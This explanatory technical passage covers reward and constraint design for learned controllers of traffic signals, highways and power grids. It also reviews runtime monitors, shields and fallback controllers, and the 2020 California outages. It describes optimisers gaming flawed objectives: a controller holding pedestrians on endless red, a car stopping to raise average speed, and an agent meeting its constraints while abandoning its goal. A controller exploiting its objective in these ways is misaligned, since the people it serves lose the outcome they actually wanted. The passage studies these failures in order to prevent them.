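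That conflict was much sharper on an open road. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) compared the candidate controllers for the trial. In simulated free-flowing traffic, a controller designed for low speeds cut fuel use by 25 or 29 percent, depending on the speed planner used with it. It did this by slowing traffic by 28 or 34 percent. This was one of the best fuel results in the comparison, but there was no congestion to smooth, so drivers would have lost time.

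The team solved this by combining two controllers, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. In free-flowing traffic, the combined controller left fuel use and speed almost unchanged. In a simulated wave of braking, it saved 17 or 23 percent of the fuel and reduced the average speed by only about 2 percent. The designers could see the problem with the low-speed controller because they had measured speed and throughput separately from fuel. If they had measured only fuel, the controller's sole objective, they might have chosen the low-speed controller.

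The trial took place in the week of 14 November 2022. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the team put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour for five days and tested both hand-designed and learned controllers. Almost 300 cameras on poles along the highway could follow both the test cars and the surrounding traffic. Jang and colleagues call the trial the largest field test of its kind up to 2023.

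*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, published on the Berkeley AI Research blog in 2025, reported that drivers appeared to use less fuel the closer they followed the automated cars. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the simulations might suggest, because the researchers estimated fuel use from the cars' recorded movements and could not rerun the same rush hour without their vehicles. The trial also used a mixture of controllers, which makes it hard to credit the result to any one reward. The trial is more useful as an example of what designers must add to a sensible-sounding goal before they can use it on a road.

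### A plain reward for a power grid

Although the highway controller needed extra terms, a recent experiment on a simulated power grid suggests that more terms don't necessarily make an objective safer. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a program to relieve overloaded lines by switching lines and changing how they connect at substations. The program was based on AlphaZero, a method best known for board games, which searches through possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

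The experiments used Grid2Op, a simulator that lets a program operate a model power grid step by step. The model had 14 substations, 20 lines and 5 generators. A run lasted up to 8,064 steps and ended early if the grid failed. When the program did nothing, runs lasted 847 steps on average.

The researchers compared six rewards and reported average peaks for four of them:

| Reward | What it counts | Average steps survived at best |
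|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 for each step the grid keeps running, 0 for failure or an illegal action | 7,937 |
| Original AlphaZero reward | Heavily loaded lines and disconnected lines | 7,486 |
| Energy loss | Share of generated power that reaches customers | 6,705 |
| Composite | Operating costs, overloads, distance from the standard layout and spare capacity | 4,484 |

Zetto and colleagues suggest that the composite reward created conflicts between smaller goals. To save a grid, a program may have to temporarily accept heavier loads on some lines or an unusual arrangement of connections. A reward that penalises these can steer the search away from the move that prevents a blackout. The survival reward avoids this problem because it treats all working layouts as equally good.

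The comparison favours the survival reward because the researchers scored every program on how long the grid survived. The composite reward also covers operating costs and spare capacity, which the ranking doesn't measure. The search chose actions by how long the grid would last, so a plain reward may suit this method better than it suits other methods. The energy-loss program trained so slowly that it ran out of time, which may have lowered its score. The grid was also tiny compared with a national one.

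A real operator could not use survival as its whole specification, because a grid that ran for a month with every line at 99 percent of its rating would score as well as one with plenty of spare capacity. The program would keep spare capacity only to the extent that it helped the grid survive the faults that occurred in training. The operator would have to add N-1 security as a constraint, as in the three-bus grid.

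The number of terms in an objective matters less than whether the objective as a whole measures the result people want, which is why the highway and grid results are consistent. Keeping the grid running is close to what people want from a grid, so extra terms were mostly a hindrance. Saving fuel is only a side benefit of a journey, so the designers had to add the journey itself to the objective.

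### Eight checks before training

Designers can look for many of these faults before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four means there is a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The checks were written for self-driving cars, but all eight apply to the junction.

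| Check | What might go wrong at the junction |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a way of behaving instead of measuring a result? | A bonus for changing the lights leads to constant changes, each of which wastes time |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | A permanent red scores better than a 180-second cycle |
| How much risk does it accept? | A small gain in speed outweighs a collision |
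| Has the controller learned to exploit a loophole? | It holds cars back at a point where the loops cannot detect them |
| Is anything missing? | Nobody counts pedestrians |
| Does it count anything twice? | Queue length and waiting time both penalise the same queue, so busy roads get extra weight |
| Did the designers adjust it by trial and error? | They changed the weights until one simulation looked right |
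| Is the description of the task complete? | Nobody has stated that training runs end after an hour, when the trapped cars vanish uncounted |

**Results and methods.** The first check, based on a standard textbook rule, is whether the objective rewards what people want to achieve rather than the designer's idea of how to achieve it. Designers may be tempted to reward the method because the result can come too late to help the system learn much. For example, a car may drive for an hour before it arrives, but a small bonus for staying in the middle of the lane lets it learn during the trip. Engineers call this reward shaping.

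Shaping can backfire when the method it encourages doesn't produce the intended result. Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on learned driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping and another two arguably did. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the extra rewards separate from the true one, so that designers can report both.

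By this standard, the gap penalties on Interstate 24 probably count as shaping, because keeping a gap is a way of driving, not something passengers want for its own sake. The part of the grid's composite reward that favours the standard layout probably counts too. The gap penalties seem to have been worth the risk, but the layout term may not have been. This suggests that the check should allow shaping when there is a good reason for it.

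**Comparing outcomes.** The second check needs no software. The designers write down two outcomes that almost everybody would rank the same way, then work out whether the better one gets the higher score. Four of the five measures in the junction table failed this check. It is hard to think of the right pair. Designers who haven't imagined a permanent red will compare two reasonable timings, and throughput will pass the check.

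**Weighing collisions against delay.** The third check is to calculate how much risk the weights allow. Suppose the engineers subtract 1 point for each second that a vehicle waits and 10,000 points for a collision. If a new plan saves six seconds for each of 1,860 vehicles an hour, it gains 11,160 points an hour, so the controller would accept it even if it caused a collision every hour. Most people would be appalled by that trade-off, but it is hard to see in the weights without doing the multiplication. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing a driving reward in money, which would at least make such trade-offs visible.

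Most of the published driving rewards failed at least some of the tests in these first three checks, and on some tests every reward failed. Knox and colleagues don't conclude that the research was poor. The papers were experiments, and nobody was about to put their controllers on the road. But the researchers were specialists publishing mostly in leading venues, so an engineer in a city traffic department should not expect to do better by instinct.

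**Trial and error.** The seventh check concerns how the reward was tuned. When an engineer repeatedly trains a controller, sees it do something silly and adjusts the reward, the reward gradually comes to suit one learning program and one simulator. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found that a reward tuned with one learning algorithm could work badly with another. They also watched experts design rewards and found that many judged each action in each situation by itself. The algorithm maximises the total over a whole run, so a string of small rewards can outweigh what the expert cared about most.

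Observing a trained controller is still useful. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers use what they see to improve how the reward measures results, not to steer the controller towards behaviour that looks right. If the signals keep pedestrians waiting, designers following this advice would add pedestrians' waiting time to the objective. Designers trying to correct the behaviour directly might instead add a bonus for moving to the next phase, which helps in this simulation but may have a different effect on a wider road.

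### How far the checks can go

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method for validating a reward other than this one, which it criticises as hard to apply. It is sensible to ask whether a reward encourages bad behaviour, but nobody can work out the answer by hand in a setting as complicated as a road. The review calls for automatic methods and suggests starting with programs that generate critical driving situations. Developers could then test a reward on thousands of difficult cases, although someone would still have to define a good outcome in each.

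The criticism is fair for the fourth check, which depends on finding a loophole. It applies less to the comparisons and the arithmetic, which took a few lines for the junction and exposed the permanent red without a simulator.

When a trained controller behaves badly, designers can also help find the cause by scoring both its actual behaviour and the behaviour they wanted on the objective. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the objective is at fault, and better training will make things worse. The car on the ramp is an example, because stopping raised the average speed. If the good behaviour scores higher, the objective may be fine, and the controller has failed to find or carry out the better policy.

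Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second kind in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. They simulated a road with three traffic lights and rewarded the controller for keeping the longest queue short. Under a hidden rule, if the controller repeated a certain pattern of light changes three times, the road became permanently busier, as if navigation apps had identified a fast route and sent more drivers there.

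A controller that received only the current state of the road set off the congestion in 88.4 percent of its test runs, compared with 2.8 percent for one that learned to keep track of the pattern. Both had the same objective, on which the first scored about 29 points and the second about 64. The reward already favoured the right behaviour, so changing it would have been a mistake, and the first controller instead needed a memory of what it had done.

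Designers can do the same calculation in advance for each entry in a hazard table. In the load-shedding example, cutting power to the gas plant scores best. The designers could add a penalty for lost gas supply, but then they would need to know how much generation depends on each plant at any moment, and a wrong figure would bring the danger back. Where an unsafe action scores best and nobody can confidently set the penalty for it, the specification needs a constraint that rules the action out whatever its score.

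## Writing the constraints

Designers can state the same limit in several ways, but only some of them rule out an action regardless of its benefits. The simplest is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the objective each time the controller breaks the limit. With a penalty, an optimiser will still break the limit whenever doing so raises the rest of the objective by more than the penalty.

### A penalty that is too low

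Suppose a grid program can save $4,500 an hour by leaving no spare capacity on a line, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout each hour. To deter this, the designers subtract $1 million from the program's score for each blackout.

The program maximises its average score, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million lowers that average by only $1,000. The shortcut still scores $3,500 an hour better than the safe plan, so the program takes it every hour. The city can then expect a blackout about once every 1,000 hours, or 42 days.

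The penalty must exceed $4.5 million to make the shortcut unprofitable. This threshold depends on how much the program can save and how likely a blackout is, not on how much harm a blackout does. If a heat wave doubles the saving, or the program's model puts the risk at half its real value, the penalty must exceed $9 million.

If the designers set an enormous penalty to be safe, tiny risks would dominate the program's decisions. With a penalty of $1 billion for a blackout, the program would spend up to $1,000 an hour to avoid a one-in-a-million hourly chance of one, even if nobody thought that worthwhile.

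A cap on probability avoids this guesswork. The designers might require the chance of a blackout to be at most 1 in 100,000 in every hour, or about one blackout in 11 years. The shortcut carries a hundred times the allowed risk, so the cap forbids it whether it saves $4,500 or $4.5 million. The designers still need a good estimate of the risk, but not of the possible savings.

The words "in every hour" matter because a cap on the yearly average alone would allow the program to take the shortcut in one hour out of a hundred, provided the other hours carried no risk.

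### Six ways to state a limit

The table gives six versions of a limit on a power line rated at 150 MW.

| Form | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the objective | Each hour of overload costs $10,000 | The program overloads the line whenever that saves more |
| Hard limit | The flow must never exceed 150 MW | There may be no plan that satisfies it |
| Budget on expected violations | On average, at most 5 hours of overload a year | Good years can make up for a very bad one |
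| Cap on probability | In each hour, the chance of an overload is at most 1 percent | A huge overload counts the same as a small one |
| Cap on the average of the worst cases | In the worst 1 percent of hours, the flow averages at most 160 MW | It takes a lot of data to estimate rare cases |
| Rule about sequences | After an overload starts, the flow must return to 150 MW within 10 minutes | The program must keep track of what has already happened |

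Hard limits suit things that the controller sets directly. For example, a signal controller can easily follow a rule never to show green to two crossing streams of traffic. Hard limits are less suited to results that depend partly on chance, because no operator can promise that a grid will never have a blackout.

Suppose a power line has a limit of 150 MW. Over 1,000 hours, one plan overloads it by 5 MW for 10 hours, and another overloads it by 150 MW for 5 hours. In all its other busy hours, the line carries exactly 150 MW. Both plans meet a 1 percent cap on the probability of an overload, and the second scores better on that measure because it overloads the line half as often. But the average flow in the worst 10 hours is 155 MW under the first plan and 225 MW under the second, so a 160 MW cap on that average rejects only the second, more dangerous plan. Finance specialists call this average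 the conditional value at risk.

Engineers can write rules about sequences of events in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the junction, they might write "always, if somebody presses the button, pedestrians eventually get a green light". This rule prevents the endless red, but a green light next week would satisfy it. Some versions of temporal logic allow deadlines, so the engineers can replace "eventually" with "within 90 seconds".

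A rule of this kind could also have covered one of the omissions in MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. After pushing the nose down once, the program would have had to wait until the measured angle returned to normal before doing so again. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, that would probably have limited MCAS to one push instead of more than 20.

### Training a controller to meet a budget

In reinforcement learning, designers can state a budget on expected violations through a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a threshold. The task is to find the policy π that makes

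J_R(π) as large as possible, subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every limit k.

Here J_R(π) is the policy's average total reward per run, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. J_k(π) is the total for cost k, calculated the same way, and d_k is the highest total the designers will accept.

The best policy for such a problem may have to choose at random. In the grid example with a yearly average, a program that takes the shortcut in one randomly chosen hour out of a hundred stays within the limit and saves more than one that never takes it. A budget limits how often the program takes the unsafe action but does not forbid it, so designers should use one only for actions they can tolerate occasionally.

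A common way to train such a policy is to combine the reward and the limits into one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k)

Each multiplier λ_k sets how heavily the training program penalizes exceeding limit k. The program alternates between improving the policy with the current multipliers and checking each constrained quantity against its threshold. It raises the multiplier if the quantity is above the threshold and lowers it, though never below zero, if the quantity is below.

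Suppose the engineers allow pedestrians to wait too long in at most 1 percent of signal cycles, and after each policy is tested, the training program changes the multiplier by ten times the difference between the measured rate and this threshold. The multiplier starts at 0, and the first policy makes pedestrians wait too long in 31 percent of cycles, so the multiplier rises by 10 × 0.30, to 3. The next policy lowers the rate to 6 percent, and the multiplier rises by 10 × 0.05, to 3.5. When the rate drops to 0.5 percent, the multiplier falls slightly, to 3.45.

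The result is still a penalty, but the training program sets its size. In the blackout example, the program would raise the penalty until the shortcut was no longer worthwhile, so nobody would have to calculate the $4.5 million figure. For a linear problem such as the three-bus dispatch, the final multiplier is the constraint's shadow price.

The policy will break its limits many times before the prices settle, so this training belongs in a simulator.

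### Why thresholds are easier to choose than weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested how hard it is to find the right penalties by hand in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Working with the games company Ubisoft, they studied a character that learns to move around a virtual arena. It had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 percent of the time.

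The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced characters that met it, and many of those characters also reached the goal well. Adding the lava requirement made 49 combinations of weights, and only two produced a character that met both requirements and performed well. All three requirements together made 343 combinations, and none succeeded. Low weights led the character to ignore the requirements, and high weights interfered with reaching the goal.

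Roy and colleagues then stated the requirements as thresholds. They scored each unwanted behaviour 1 whenever it occurred and 0 otherwise, so its average score was the share of time the character spent doing it. A designer who wants the character in lava at most 1 percent of the time can enter 0.01. With other kinds of score, designers may first have to train a controller without limits to find a reasonable threshold.

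This worked well for one requirement at a time, but harder cases needed more. When the researchers set an impossible limit, that the character must never touch the ground, the multiplier for that limit grew without end and the training collapsed. They fixed this by scaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to one.

With five requirements at once, the character found an easy way to satisfy all of them but never reached the goal. It could not improve without breaking some of the requirements for a while. The researchers solved this by also requiring the character to reach its goal in 99 percent of runs. A traffic controller could fail in the same way, for instance by holding every light at red to avoid collisions. Designers therefore need to state the minimum service the system must provide as well as the harm it must avoid.

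The comparison is somewhat biased against weights, because an experienced engineer would search more cleverly than by trying every combination, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. Their thresholds were also far too loose for a critical system, since one percent of the time is more than 14 minutes a day.

Much stricter thresholds are hard to train for, because the training program has to measure how often the policy breaks them. Suppose it checks the blackout cap over 1,000 simulated hours. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a 37 percent chance of causing no blackouts in that time. If it did cause none, the program would lower the penalty for blackouts, even though the policy's blackout rate was a hundred times the cap. Engineers can avoid this by limiting a more frequent condition that leads to blackouts, such as a lack of spare capacity, as N-1 security does on a grid.

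*Correlated Proxies*, the paper that defines reward hacking in terms of correlation, makes the broader objection that constrained learning only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. This overstates the difficulty with weights, which the training program can find, but it is fair about the constraints, because thresholds don't help with a limit that nobody thought of.

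### Limits that nobody thought to write

Some methods try to protect things the designers forgot to mention. One penalises side effects, meaning any large change to the world that the task doesn't require. A stricter version forbids the machine to alter anything its objective omits, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed to be safe but often useless.

At the junction, the engineers could penalise the controller for changing how often each light turns green compared with the old timings. Keeping pedestrians on an endless red would then incur a large penalty, because their light would go from 40 greens an hour to none. This method doesn't require counting pedestrians, since the controller already has a record of its own lights.

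However, the designers must choose what to compare the world with. Many versions of the method use what would happen if the system did nothing. If "nothing" means leaving the lights as they are, and the main road has a green light, the endless red on the side road counts as no change. On a power grid, doing nothing may lead to a blackout.

They also have to choose how to measure change. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for altering how well the system could achieve a range of other goals. This avoids listing everything that must stay the same, but someone still has to choose the other goals. The method also suits some tasks badly, such as load shedding, whose purpose is to make a large and unpleasant change. A strong enough penalty would discourage the program from shedding any load. With a weaker penalty, the program could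 trade the change against other goals, which would bring back the problems of pricing a blackout at $1 million.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with inverse reward design. As Roy and colleagues describe it, the method treats the reward the designer wrote as a single observation of what the designer wanted. The system assumes that this reward produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and works out which true objectives would fit that assumption. In new situations, it can then avoid plans that would be terrible under any of the likely objectives.

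Suppose the engineers designed the junction's objective with a simulator in which pedestrians got a green light every cycle, whatever the controller did. The objective ignores pedestrians, but in that simulator it would have worked equally well whether or not the engineers cared about them. When the real controller can skip the pedestrian light, the omission is therefore not evidence that skipping it is acceptable, so a cautious controller would keep the light.

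The inference goes wrong if the simulator already allowed the endless red. The method assumes that the designers chose an objective that works well there, so it would treat the endless red as what they wanted. It also cannot protect anything missing from the list of things the designers might care about. A very cautious system may avoid any new action, which is a serious problem for a controller in an emergency.

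### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to guard against unforeseen harm is to penalise a controller for straying from a trusted policy, such as the old signal timings or an ordinary driver's behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who develop this idea in *Correlated Proxies*, first prove how much a new policy can gain. They measure gains in standard deviations of the two rewards under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between those rewards:

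true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies behave. It is zero if they encounter the same situations and take the same actions equally often, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does something that the trusted one rarely does. If the right-hand side is above zero, the new policy must be better on the true objective, even though nobody can measure that objective directly.

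Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the trusted driver is stopped on the ramp 1 percent of the time. If a new policy is stopped there 2 percent of the time, the formula subtracts only about 0.08 standard deviations from its proxy gain. If the new policy is stopped there half the time, the formula subtracts about 3.9, so average speed would have to rise by almost four standard deviations before the formula could show any benefit.

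The same reasoning gives a training method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The researchers couldn't calculate χ² directly, so they trained a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. From its output they estimated how much more common each situation and action was under the new policy, and they reduced the reward for the unusual ones. They alternated between training this network and training the new policy.

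Chatbot developers often use a similar penalty, but it compares only the actions two policies would choose in the same situation, so it can miss a gradual drift. In a simulation of blood glucose control, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked much like the trusted one, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing differences in actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement, for almost any way of measuring those differences.

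They tested both kinds of penalty in the highway merge with the stopped car, among other simulations. To build the trusted policy, they trained a network to imitate data from a standard model of human driving. The table shows the median true score across five training runs for the best version of each penalty. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Blood glucose (thousands) |
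|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Penalty on different situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| True reward, for comparison | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulation, training on the flawed reward alone made the true score 25 times worse than the trusted policy's. With the penalty on different situations, the same reward produced about 84 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. The simpler penalty on actions did nearly as well there but brought almost no benefit in the other two simulations. In the glucose test, the true objective was the patient's health and the flawed reward prioritized the cost of insulin. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* used the two the other way round.

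In the COVID results, the penalty prevented the disaster, but the policy achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement, presumably because the best strategy was very different from the trusted one.

Choosing the penalty's strength is a more serious difficulty. The researchers picked the best strength for each simulation by looking at the true score, which a real designer usually cannot do. In the traffic simulation, a quarter of the best strength gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Half the best strength gave a good median of −1.35, but the results varied so widely that at least one run must have failed badly.

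The theory helps somewhat, because its recommended penalty strength depends on the correlation and reaches a maximum when the correlation is close to zero. In traffic, this maximum was five times the best strength and gave a score of −1.85. That is a smaller improvement on the trusted policy than the best strength gave, but a designer could have achieved it without knowing the correlation. It makes sense to start at the maximum and weaken the penalty only with good evidence.

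The method also has limits that changing the strength cannot remove. The guarantee holds only if the new policy sticks to actions the trusted policy sometimes takes, so it cannot cover a good idea that is entirely new. In some cases, the formula cannot confirm that any policy is better, even though a better one exists within that restriction. If the old signal timings already neglected pedestrians, staying close to them preserves the neglect. Ordinary behaviour may also be the wrong model in an emergency. For example, keeping a navigation app close to normal routes does not make it safer when those routes lead into a fire.

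### When the limits conflict

Each constraint the designers add makes it more likely that at some point no plan will satisfy them all. The secure plan for the three-bus grid needs 150 MW from the generator at bus 3. If that generator is out for repairs, the program cannot both supply every customer and keep the grid safe against the loss of a line. A solver with only hard limits would report that the problem has no solution, which doesn't help an operator who needs a plan within five minutes.

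Grid market software deals with this by letting a plan break limits at set prices. Suppose the price is $1,000 an hour for each megawatt the plan falls short of N-1 security, and $10,000 an hour for each megawatt of demand it doesn't supply. Giving up security for 150 MW then costs $150,000 an hour, and disconnecting 150 MW of customers costs $1.5 million. The program therefore keeps the customers connected, at the risk of a larger blackout.

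These prices don't guarantee a strict order of priority. If disconnecting 1 MW in the right place restored 12 MW of security, it would cost $10,000 and save $12,000, so the program would disconnect customers to protect the limit with the lower price. If the designers want a strict order, the program can solve the problem in stages. It first finds the smallest possible breach of the most important limit, holds the breach at that level, and then does the same for the next limit.

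A mistake in the order of priority played some part in California's power cuts of August 2020. During an extreme heat wave, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered rotating outages on two evenings. The first affected about 492,000 customers for 15 minutes to two and a half hours, and the second affected 321,000 for up to an hour and a half.

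The *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) by CAISO, the state's utilities regulator (CPUC) and its energy commission (CEC) found no single root cause. The heat exceeded what planners had prepared for, and planning targets had not kept up with the loss of solar power in the early evening, when demand was still high. Some practices in the day-ahead market, where companies trade electricity for the next day, also made the shortage worse.

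Companies that supply customers had scheduled less demand in that market than was forecast, and some of the supply offered there was purely financial, with no power station behind it. The market software therefore accepted all the planned exports to other areas, even though real supply was tight.

CAISO runs a further check, residual unit commitment, to catch such problems. It replaces the scheduled demand with CAISO's own forecast and removes the financial supply. If too little power remains, the software has to cut exports or relax the power balance constraint, which requires supply to cover the forecast demand.

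The software made two passes through this problem. The scheduling pass cut exports in order of priority before relaxing the power balance. The pricing pass relaxed the power balance and kept exports that the grid could not support. CAISO took the final schedules from the pricing pass because of a 2014 change meant to keep schedules and prices consistent. It had applied that change to all its markets, including the residual check, which did not need it.

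The software therefore dropped the requirement to cover California's own demand and kept the exports. The real-time market then treated the exports as firm commitments. CAISO's *Report on System Market Issues August and September* (2020), from its market monitoring department, repeats the joint finding that the earlier change had unintentionally hidden the under-scheduled demand and the effect of the financial supply.

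The investigators did not estimate how much this added to the outages. CAISO, CPUC and CEC say real-time trading and emergency imports greatly reduced the effects of the day-ahead problems. They also found that during both emergencies, supply from plants without a contract to reserve capacity for California exceeded total exports, which is a reason not to blame the exports alone. The energy commission's chair said in a January 2021 release, *CAISO, CPUC, CEC Issue Final Report on Causes of August 2020*, that the final report confirmed the initial findings.

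The software was conventional optimisation, not machine learning, and nobody had deleted a limit or set a threshold wrongly. CAISO corrected the fault, starting with the market for 5 September, by going back to taking schedules from the scheduling pass. *Market Enhancements Summer 2021 Readiness*, a CAISO paper, also proposed changes to the penalty values that set priorities in its market. Designers can look for this kind of fault by testing their software on a day when the limits cannot all hold and checking which one it relaxes first. They need to repeat the test after every change, even one meant only to make prices consistent.

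## Enforcing limits from outside and specifying the fallback

In California in August 2020, the software that scheduled the power also determined which of its own limits to relax. When a limit is important, engineers usually use a separate device or program to enforce it. Because that device or program isn't optimizing a score, it can block an action no matter how well the action scores.

One reason for the separation is that an optimiser tends to pick plans that its own model gets wrong. Suppose a grid program compares 1,000 plans, and errors in its model make 10 dangerous ones look safe. A program that chose at random would pick one of the 10 only 1 percent of the time. But dangerous plans are often the cheapest, because they leave out spare capacity, so an optimiser might pick one every time. A separate check that uses a different model is less likely to be wrong about the same 10.

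The check also needs its own sensors. If the program and the check fail independently, each in one hour out of 1,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if they share a sensor that fails that often, the check gives no protection against that fault.

### The monitor in the traffic cabinet

At a typical American junction, a roadside cabinet holds the signal controller and a separate device called a conflict monitor. Engineers set the monitor with a list of the signals that may be green together. The monitor measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it responds to what the lamps receive, regardless of what the controller's software was meant to do. If two conflicting greens are on together for about half a second, the monitor cuts the controller off and sets the lamps flashing, either red in every direction or yellow on the main road and red on the side street,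 until a technician resets the monitor.

The monitor works the same way with any kind of controller, so a city can replace hand-written timings with a neural network and keep this protection. A technician can also test the whole list, because eight signals make only 28 pairs.

The endless red for pedestrians would not trigger the monitor, because conflicting signals are never green at the same time. The engineers would have to add another check, such as a timer that starts when somebody presses the button and restores the old timings if no walk signal appears within 90 seconds. Flashing lights would be a poor response to this fault, since pedestrian signals normally go dark when the others flash.

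Power grids have protective relays, which measure the current or voltage at one place and open a circuit breaker if the reading stays outside set limits. They can act within a fraction of a second, independently of the dispatch program. But a relay protects a piece of equipment, which may not be enough to protect the customers. When relays disconnect the three-bus grid's lines one after another, every relay works correctly but the customers lose electricity, so the dispatch program still needs the N-1 constraint.

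### A simple controller in reserve

Cutting off a controller is safe only if something else can take over. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, an arrangement in which a complex controller runs the system most of the time and a simple backup stands by. A switch hands control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

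The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. Suppose a program fills a water tank that overflows at 10 metres, and it can raise the level by 0.2 metres a minute. The backup can only close the inlet valve, which takes two minutes. The level may rise another 0.4 metres in that time, so the backup has to take over by 9.6 metres. If engineers later install a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the backup has to take over by 9.2 metres. If they forget to lower the switching level, the tank can overflow even though the backup works as designed.

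Control barrier functions are a more gradual method. Engineers define a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For the tank, h is 10 minus the level in metres. A filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. For the tank, this means that the level may rise each minute by at most α times the space left. With α at 0.1, it may rise by 0.5 metres a minute when the tank is half full, by 0.1 when the level is 9 metres, and not at all at 10 metres. When the program asks for a faster rise, the filter substitutes the closest rate that the rule allows.

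If the tank starts below the limit and the filter always follows this rule, the level provably never passes 10 metres. The proof assumes that the model is right, that an allowed action always exists and that the equipment responds at once. With the slow valve, the level would keep rising after the filter's stop command, so the engineers would have to include the delay in the calculation.

### How a shield checks an action

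A shield does a similar job for a controller that makes separate decisions, such as which power line to switch. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes one that repeats the same routine at every step:

1. The policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead to predict the next state, f(s, a).
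3. It calculates the loading ρ of every line, which is the power on the line divided by the line's rating.
4. If the highest loading is within the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield replaces it.

In symbols, the action passes if

max ρ_ℓ(f(s, a)) ≤ ρ_max

where the maximum is over all lines ℓ. The main text of the paper usually sets ρ_max at 1, and the appendix uses 0.98 to leave a small margin.

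The paper also describes the replacement in two different ways. In the main text, the shield searches a small set of prepared actions for the safe one closest to what the policy proposed. In the appendix, it does nothing for that step. Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a line has just failed and its neighbours are overloaded, a shield that does nothing leaves them overloaded.

On the three-bus grid, such a shield would reject the cheapest plan, which loads line 1-3 to 1.33 times its rating. A plan that draws 147 MW from each of buses 1 and 2 and 6 MW from bus 3 would pass, because it loads both lines into bus 3 to exactly 0.98 times their rating. If line 1-3 then fails, line 2-3 has to carry 294 MW, almost twice its rating.

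The shield allowed a plan that is one fault away from a blackout because its rule covers only the intact grid. To enforce N-1 security, it would also have to simulate the loss of each of the three lines and three generators, for a total of seven simulations per proposed action. On a real grid with thousands of components, engineers would need a fast simulator or a shorter list of failures to check.

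### Malik's tests

Malik trained policies in Grid2Op, the power grid simulator that Zetto and colleagues used, and capped each run at 200 steps. In the stress test, a line failed. One controller combined the shield with a two-level policy, in which the upper level chooses broad changes to the grid's layout and the lower level handles the safety check.

| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Shield interventions per run |
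|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | None |
| Normal | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Normal | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Line failure | Policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | None |
| Line failure | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line failure | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the policy survive about 14 percent longer in normal conditions. A policy that chose actions at random survived only 102 steps with the same shield, so a shield can block some bad actions without ensuring that the remaining ones are good.

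The shield helped much more after a line failure, when it roughly tripled the policy's survival. But peak loading still averaged 1.14, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce, so the limit was not the hard guarantee Malik describes. Perhaps no available action could prevent the overload once the line had failed, or the overload took more than one step to develop. Malik lists the one-step look-ahead as a limitation and suggests checking several steps ahead.

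The two-level policy survived every run, and the shield intervened only about once every four runs, so the policy seems mostly responsible for the result. The stress test did not include the two-level policy without a shield, so the shield's contribution is unknown.

On a larger grid that the policies had not trained on, all four versions survived all 200 steps. The ordinary policy without a shield had a peak loading of 0.88, close to the full system's 0.87. This result is hard to reconcile with Malik's conclusion that an ordinary policy is not enough for grid control.

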